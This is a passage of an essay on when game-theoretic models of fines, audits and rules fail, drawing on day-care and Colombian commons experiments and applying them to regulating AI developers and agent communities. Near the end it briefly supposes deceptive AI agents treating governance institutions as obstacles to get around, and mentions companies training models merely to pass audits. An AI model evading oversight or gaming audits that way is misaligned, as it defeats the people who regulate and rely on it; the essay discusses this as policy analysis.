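The centres had about 34 children each, and late pick-ups rose from roughly 5% to 10% of the total under the fine and didn't fall when it ended. Parents knew that the staff would notice if they were late, so the expected fine was the full 10 shekels. In the two-firm model, a fine that small may have no effect, but it can't double the rate of offending.

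Gneezy and Rustichini set out one explanation as a game with hidden information and perfectly selfish players, in which nobody's motives change. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents couldn't be sure of the consequences of repeated lateness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that coming late is worth 15 shekels to a parent who sees a 2% chance that it will lose the child's place, which the parent values at 1,000. The expected penalty is 20, so the parent comes on time. A fine of 10 then convinces the parent that the owner is mild and will do nothing worse. The expected penalty falls to 10, which makes coming late worthwhile. When the fine ends, the parent still believes that the owner is mild, so coming late remains worthwhile.

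Their other explanation, which gives the paper its title, is that parents had treated the teacher's patience as a favour they shouldn't abuse, but the fine led them to treat it as a service they could buy. This account needs an extra norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", to explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either explanation.

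Adding one sentence to the notice about the fine, warning that frequent offenders might lose their place, could separate the two explanations. Parents would then have no reason to think the owner lenient, so occasional lateness should rise only if they had started to see it as something they could buy.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment with changes suggested by the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein. Most notably, the managers agreed to let Rubinstein phone them and ask about the experiment. Lateness rose again in the six centres with the fine, and this time it rose further after the fine ended. The families that had been late most often beforehand increased their lateness most. That fits the hidden-information account slightly better than the guilt account, since one might expect guilt to have been restraining the punctual families.

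Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who didn't do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Making defaulters pay the partner a fine had no effect on average performance, because selfish participants did the task more often and pro-social ones did it less. Ordinary altruism can't explain why the pro-social participants did it less. Someone who values the partner's gain at half their own still loses on balance by paying the fine, so the fine should make them more willing to do the task.

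When the fine went to the experimenter, pro-social participants complied more. A fine on an AI developer might likewise look more like the price of a breach if the money goes to the customers the developer harmed rather than to the state.

### A quota on firewood

*Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999) describes a game played in rural Colombia by 112 people who depend on local forests. In each round, each villager in a group of eight privately chose how many months, from 0 to 8, to spend collecting firewood, which caused erosion and spoiled everyone's water. A group does best if each person chooses 1 month and earns 645 points. In equilibrium, each person chooses 6 months and earns 155 points.

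After at least eight rounds, nine groups could talk between rounds, and the other five instead faced a quota of 1 month. Each person had a 1 in 16 chance of an audit and lost 100 points for every excess month an audit found. The expected penalty of 6.25 points per excess month was too low to ensure full compliance, but in theory it would lower the equilibrium to 5 months and raise earnings by 73%, even after penalties.

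Without any rule, the villagers had done better than the theory predicted, collecting for about 4.3 months. Under the quota they dropped below 2 months in the first round, then drifted back to 4.1 months by the last three rounds. Groups that were allowed to talk averaged 3.5 months and did not drift back.

Earnings in the regulated groups fell from 403 points a round just before the quota to 366 at the end. Penalties probably account for about half of that loss, since a person who exceeds the quota by three months loses about 19 points a round on average. The evidence for crowding out comes mainly from the gap between what people chose and what would have earned them the most, which shrank from 3.5 months to 1.7. One group kept almost perfectly to the quota, and the published averages imply that the other four ended at about 4.9 months, within half a month of the purely selfish choice.

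With only five groups, at least four would move in the same direction 37.5% of the time even if the quota had no consistent effect. No groups kept playing without either talk or a quota, so the design also can't show how behaviour would have changed with time alone.

Velez, Murphy and Stranlund (2006), in *Centralized and Decentralized Management of Local Common Pool Resources*, ran a larger experiment with 300 people in three Colombian regions that depend on fishing. The equilibrium harvest was again 6 units, and the best harvest for the group was 1. With no rule, people harvested 4.84 units on average. The table shows how much each arrangement reduced that average.

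| Reduction in harvest | Caribbean | Magdalena | Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | 1.82 | 2.28 | 0.98 |
| Low penalty | 0.69 | 1.88 | 3.47 |
| Low penalty and talk | 3.28 | 1.54 | 2.81 |
| Medium penalty | 1.61 | 2.12 | 2.05 |
| Medium penalty and talk | 1.17 | 2.63 | 2.83 |

On its own, the low penalty reduced harvests in every region, even though it was too small to change the equilibrium. People showed more restraint than the payoffs can explain, which is the opposite of crowding out. When people could also talk, adding a penalty produced better results than talk alone in three of the six cases, worse results in two and no clear difference in one.

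On the Pacific coast, where a penalty always helped, government regulators had the strongest presence and fishers broadly accepted the need for rules. On the Magdalena, where a local association made its own rules, the low penalty made talk less effective. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside rules may work better where people are used to them. The study had only four groups for each arrangement in each region, so this is a hypothesis to test elsewhere.

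Research on payments for good behaviour is also mixed. Early studies often found crowding out, while later ones point to many cases in which incentives work, according to IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, pooled experiments with 2,894 resource users and found that payments increased conservation, with no crowding out after they stopped. Moros and Vélez report the same for 676 Colombian farmers. These findings don't show that fines are safe, because a fine can seem to permit harm in a way that a payment doesn't. But a designer shouldn't assume that every incentive weakens people's sense of duty.

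### Can an analyst measure a conscience in advance?

Game models have a place for motives of this kind in Crawford and Ostrom's delta parameter, δ. Nor does Ostrom's framework require fixed preferences, since rules help to shape the preferences that people bring to a situation, as *Laws, norms and the institutional analysis and development framework* explains. So let δ₀ be the value of the norm before a fine and δ₁ its value afterwards. If the expected fine is *qF*, the fine makes compliance more attractive only when

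*qF* > δ₀ − δ₁.

A fine can make a parent late only if it lowers the value of the punctuality norm to that parent by more than 10 shekels. If δ stays at δ₁ when the fine ends, lateness should rise a little more, as it did in both studies. The formula fits these results well, but with a different δ₁ it would have fitted a fall in lateness equally well. It helps a designer only if someone can estimate δ₁ before the rule takes effect.

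Past behaviour is a poor guide to how people will respond to a new rule. The three regions in Velez and colleagues' experiment harvested about the same amount when there were no rules, but responded very differently to the low penalty. An analyst could not have inferred δ₁ from even a perfect estimate of δ₀ in each region.

Asking people about norms is more promising. Teixeira (2024), in *Fines vs. Fees*, let participants take money from one another. In some rounds taking anything carried a fixed penalty, which one set of participants paid beforehand, as a fee, and another afterwards, as a fine. The fee reduced the total taken, while a fine of the same size had no significant effect. Under both, people took money less often but took more when they did. (Some of that increase could be simple arithmetic. A person who wants to split 200 and 800 evenly takes 300, but takes 350 if a penalty of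 100 has to come out of the total. Teixeira's design allows for this.)

Teixeira also asked participants what others would do and what they ought to do. With a penalty in place, participants expected fewer people to take money but thought taking a large amount was more acceptable. These shifts explained part of the change in behaviour, but not why the fee worked better than the fine.

A designer could therefore describe a draft rule to the people it will cover and ask how they would judge someone who broke it. Their answers should indicate whether δ is likely to rise or fall, but measuring the change reliably would require a trial of the rule. If the rule covers AI developers, the designer should ask their employees. Engineers who would object to a skipped safety test when their company has publicly promised testing might say nothing once lawyers handle the matter and the company budgets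 for fines.

### Players who know each other

In *Economic Action and Social Structure*, a 1985 article, the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that economists tend to imagine people as strangers who calculate alone, while some sociologists imagine people who simply obey norms they absorbed as children. He thought both leave out people's actual relationships, in which economic action is *embedded*. The same payoff table could describe a burning theatre, where strangers may trample one another to reach the exit, and a burning house, where a family does not because each member can count on the others.

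Relationships can also defeat a rule. Granovetter cites Melville Dalton's study of a chemical plant where head office ordered counts of spare parts. Managers on good terms warned one another and moved the parts they wanted to hide, including some to departments the auditors had already checked. A model that gave the auditors a fixed detection rate would leave out the friendships that determined that rate.

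An ordinary game can include some of these social influences once a modeller notices them. Auditors on vigilant pay invest in detection tools that cost 1 if *gm* > 1, where *g* is the payment and *m* is the chance that the government finds a violation they missed. If auditors who avoid finding faults can expect job offers from AI companies worth 2 on average, the condition becomes *gm* > 3. When the government finds half of the missed violations, the payment then has to exceed 6 instead of 2. But it would also be a mistake to treat every relationship as a bribe, because engineers tell auditors they trust about undocumented problems.

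Tom Burns and Anna Gomolińska went further in *The Theory of Socially Embedded Games*, published in 2000. In their theory, players enter a game in social roles. Each role comes with a *rule complex*, which is a set of values, beliefs, permitted moves and ways of judging what is appropriate. The same payoff table can therefore lead to different outcomes among friends, rivals and strangers.

If the two firms from the first example are rivals who care only about finishing ahead, both skip the safety test. Skipping puts a firm 7 ahead of a rival that tests, and keeps it level with a rival that skips instead of 7 behind. If the firms are partners who care about their combined profit, both test without needing the threat of a fine, because the total is 12 when both test, 11 when only one does and 8 when neither does.

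So far, that amounts to choosing different payoffs for the same game form. Burns and Gomolińska also let players reinterpret their relationship or rewrite the rules during play. This is more realistic, but it makes the theory harder to test, because an analyst can explain an unexpected result by saying that the players had come to see each other differently. To avoid this, the analyst has to use interviews or records before play begins to establish how the players see each other.

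Frey and colleagues cite this theory among many calls for "descriptive" game theory, which aims to represent a real institution faithfully even if the resulting game has too many equilibria to predict anything. One model they mention, by Kimmich, represents the governance of an irrigation system as six linked games to trace how a change in one affects the others. A fieldworker can use a model this detailed to decide whom to interview next. But adding detail doesn't by itself capture what a move means to the players. A model may record every meeting between an auditor and a company without showing whether the company regards the auditor as a colleague, a supplier or a spy.

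### Five ways to draw the boundary badly

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, a 2019 paper by Andrew Selbst and colleagues, criticizes research on fair machine learning. It describes five traps for people who abstract a technical problem from its social setting. All five apply to a model of an AI audit rule.

| Trap | The mistake | In a model of an AI audit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The model covers too little of the system | The auditor is a player, but the executives who decide what to do about a bad report are not |
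| Portability | A design moves to a setting it doesn't suit | Detection rates come from financial audits, where auditors know what they are looking for |
| Formalism | A formula replaces a concept that people dispute | "Unsafe" is a yes-or-no fact, though people disagree about which risks are acceptable |
| Ripple effect | The new system changes the setting around it | Companies train models to pass the audit, and staff leave safety to the auditor |
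| Solutionism | The best answer may not be a technical one | The analyst compares ways to pay auditors when no available test can detect the danger |

Every model leaves something out, so a list of omissions is easy to overuse. An omission is serious when including it would reverse the recommendation, and an analyst can often check this by adding a rough version of the missing piece. For example, if companies learn to pass the test without becoming safer, then paying auditors to run it more thoroughly achieves very little, and the main argument for paying them to be vigilant fails.

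That check works for framing and ripple effects, and the Colombian experiments show how to approach portability, by repeating a trial in several places. The check can't settle the other two. Modellers can't determine who should define an acceptable risk by adding a variable, and they won't learn from comparing audit rules that the real choice is whether to release the product at all.

### Who sets the goal?

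Mechanism designers often describe themselves as engineers who take goals from policymakers and find rules that achieve them. The economist Zoë Hitzig questions this division of labour in *The Normative Gap*, a 2020 article about the assignment of children to public schools in Boston. She argues that the goals a model can state precisely differ from the values at stake in the policy, and that moving between them takes moral judgement.

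In a simple example, three children apply to three schools that have one place each. Ann and Ben prefer school X, then Y, then Z. Cal prefers Y, then X, then Z. Ben has top priority at X, and Ann at Y. Boston's old method gave out places permanently, starting with first choices. Ben gets X and Cal gets Y, so Ann has to go to Z even though she had priority over Cal at Y. She would have got Y if she had falsely listed it as her first choice.

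In 2005 the city switched to *deferred acceptance*, in which every school place is provisional until the process ends. After losing X, Ann can still displace Cal from Y, and Cal goes to Z. Families no longer gain by misstating their preferences, which protects those who don't know how to rank schools strategically.

The new method is fairer in one respect, but one child still goes to Z. The model takes as given how good each school is, how many places it has and who has priority there, and a parent might regard any of those as the main injustice. An analyst who reports that the new method is "fair" is answering a narrower question than the parent's.

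Online platforms use mechanism design to run advertising markets and other services in which they have a stake themselves. In *Design Choices* (2021), Salomé Viljoen, Jake Goldenfein and Lee McGuigan argue that mechanism design has become a tool for exploiting an advantage in information, controlling participants and distributing costs in ways that benefit the designer.

In a standard auction model, two advertisers compete for one slot, and each values it at a random amount between 0 and 1. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, so honest bidding is best. On average, the platform earns 0.33 and the advertisers gain 0.33 between them. A platform that wants the most revenue sets a minimum price of 0.5. Honest bidding is still best, but the platform now earns 0.42, the advertisers gain 0.17, and the slot stays empty a quarter of the time. The theory can be used equally well to find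 the minimum price that maximises revenue or the one that maximises total value. The people who see the advertisements aren't players in either version.

Defenders of formal models can answer that critics found these choices because they were written down. A model with listed players, payoffs and a stated goal gives opponents more to dispute than a minister's claim that a rule is "balanced". In the fishing game, changing the measure of the worse-off fisher's outcome reversed the ranking of a custom and a race, and anyone could check the calculation.

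The answer is good, but making a model open isn't enough. Opponents also need access to the data and the skill to build a rival version, and companies usually have more of both than the public does. A regulator that relies on a model of AI audits could pay for a second one in which groups outside the industry choose the players and payoffs. If the same rule does best in both models, the dispute about goals matters less to that decision. Otherwise, the choice of rule is a political question that the regulator can't leave to modellers.

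### Fables and credible worlds

Rubinstein, who had pressed for checks on the day-care research, doesn't expect forecasts from game theory. In *Economic Fables* he compares an economic model to a fable, a simplified story that helps people think about life but can't settle what they should do in a particular case. On this view, a model's result is the wrong kind of reason to set a fine at 10.

Robert Sugden defends a stronger role for models in *Credible Worlds* (2000). One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which counters of two kinds are placed on a board and a counter moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Even when the rule allows counters to stay where they are in a local minority, they usually end up in separate clusters. Sugden treats the board as an imaginary world that could be real, like the world of a realistic novel. If mild preferences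 for similar neighbours produce segregation there, under many variations of the model, we have some reason to suspect that they do so in actual cities. This is similar to an inference from one city to another, and its strength depends on how closely the model resembles the actual cities.

Sugden's account is closer to how designers use these models, but credibility is a weak test of a model. Gneezy and Rustichini found that more parents came late after day-care centres introduced a fine for lateness, even though they call the prediction that a fine would reduce lateness "extremely plausible".

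Some of a model's conclusions also deserve more trust than others. In the game with inspectors who need violations, heavier fines reduced enforcement and left violations unchanged. The mechanism is easy to recognise, and it gives a legislature a reason to look at how inspectors are paid. The same game found that one-third of developers break the rules, but that figure came from invented costs, so it gives a legislature no basis for budgeting for prosecutions.

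### A blueprint from sociology

Because games leave out so much of society, a designer could start from a theory of society instead. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) does this for large populations of AI agents that meet on the open internet. It uses the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory that every viable social system must obtain resources, pursue collective goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Dividing each of these four functions into the same four again gives sixteen cells, which serve as a checklist of institutions. Dispute resolution, for instance, is one of the cells under coordination.

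Ruan applies the checklist to OpenClaw, a system whose users run autonomous agents, and to the services around it, including Moltbook, a social network for agents. Moltbook has more than 770,000 registered agents, of which about 12% were active during one study. Ruan splits each cell of the checklist into four yes-or-no indicators and finds evidence for at most 19% of the 64 indicators, or about 12. Most of the indicators with evidence concern technical infrastructure. Institutions for collective decisions and for preserving values are the scarcest, and none of the twelve expected channels between the four functions works.

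The checklist draws attention to things that a game between an auditor and a company would leave out, such as how new agents learn the community's values. But it probably doesn't predict anything. Ruan calls the framework a "design specification" and says it isn't a behavioural prediction. If a community of agents thrived with most of the checklist's cells empty, a defender of the framework could reply that the community was not yet a full social system, which is how Ruan already describes OpenClaw. Ruan also interprets a leak of 1.5 million access tokens and an attack with 1,184 malicious add-ons as symptoms of missing institutions, but well-governed companies suffer leaks and attacks too.

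To make the theory testable, Ruan could state in advance which empty cells should lead to which failures, and independent coders could score several dozen agent communities on the 64 indicators without knowing their safety records. Researchers would then compare incidents over the following year, adjusting for community size, since large communities attract more attackers and have more time and money to build institutions. A better test would add one missing institution, such as a court for disputes, to some randomly chosen communities and not to others.

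Even then, the blueprint would need game theory, because the checklist can show that a community has no court but not whether agents would obey one. Ruan accepts that deceptive agents will treat institutions as obstacles to get around, and turns to mechanism design and cryptography for enforcement.

### A larger model or a different method

When a critic names a missing factor that a game can represent, such as a parent's uncertainty about the owner, an auditor's hope of a job or an executive's ability to ignore a report, the analyst should add it to the model and check whether the recommended rule changes. This takes little work and often turns a general complaint about abstraction into a specific disagreement about a number.

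A rule that may change people's motives needs a trial, because the new payoffs may not exist until people have lived under it. The trial should include follow-up after the rule ends, since the harm from the day-care fine persisted after the fine was removed. Researchers should use fieldwork to learn what a relationship means to the players, preferably before anyone builds the game model. A public process with the authority to decide should settle disputes about whose losses count or how much risk is acceptable. A model can inform that process only after the participants have had a chance to change the model's terms.
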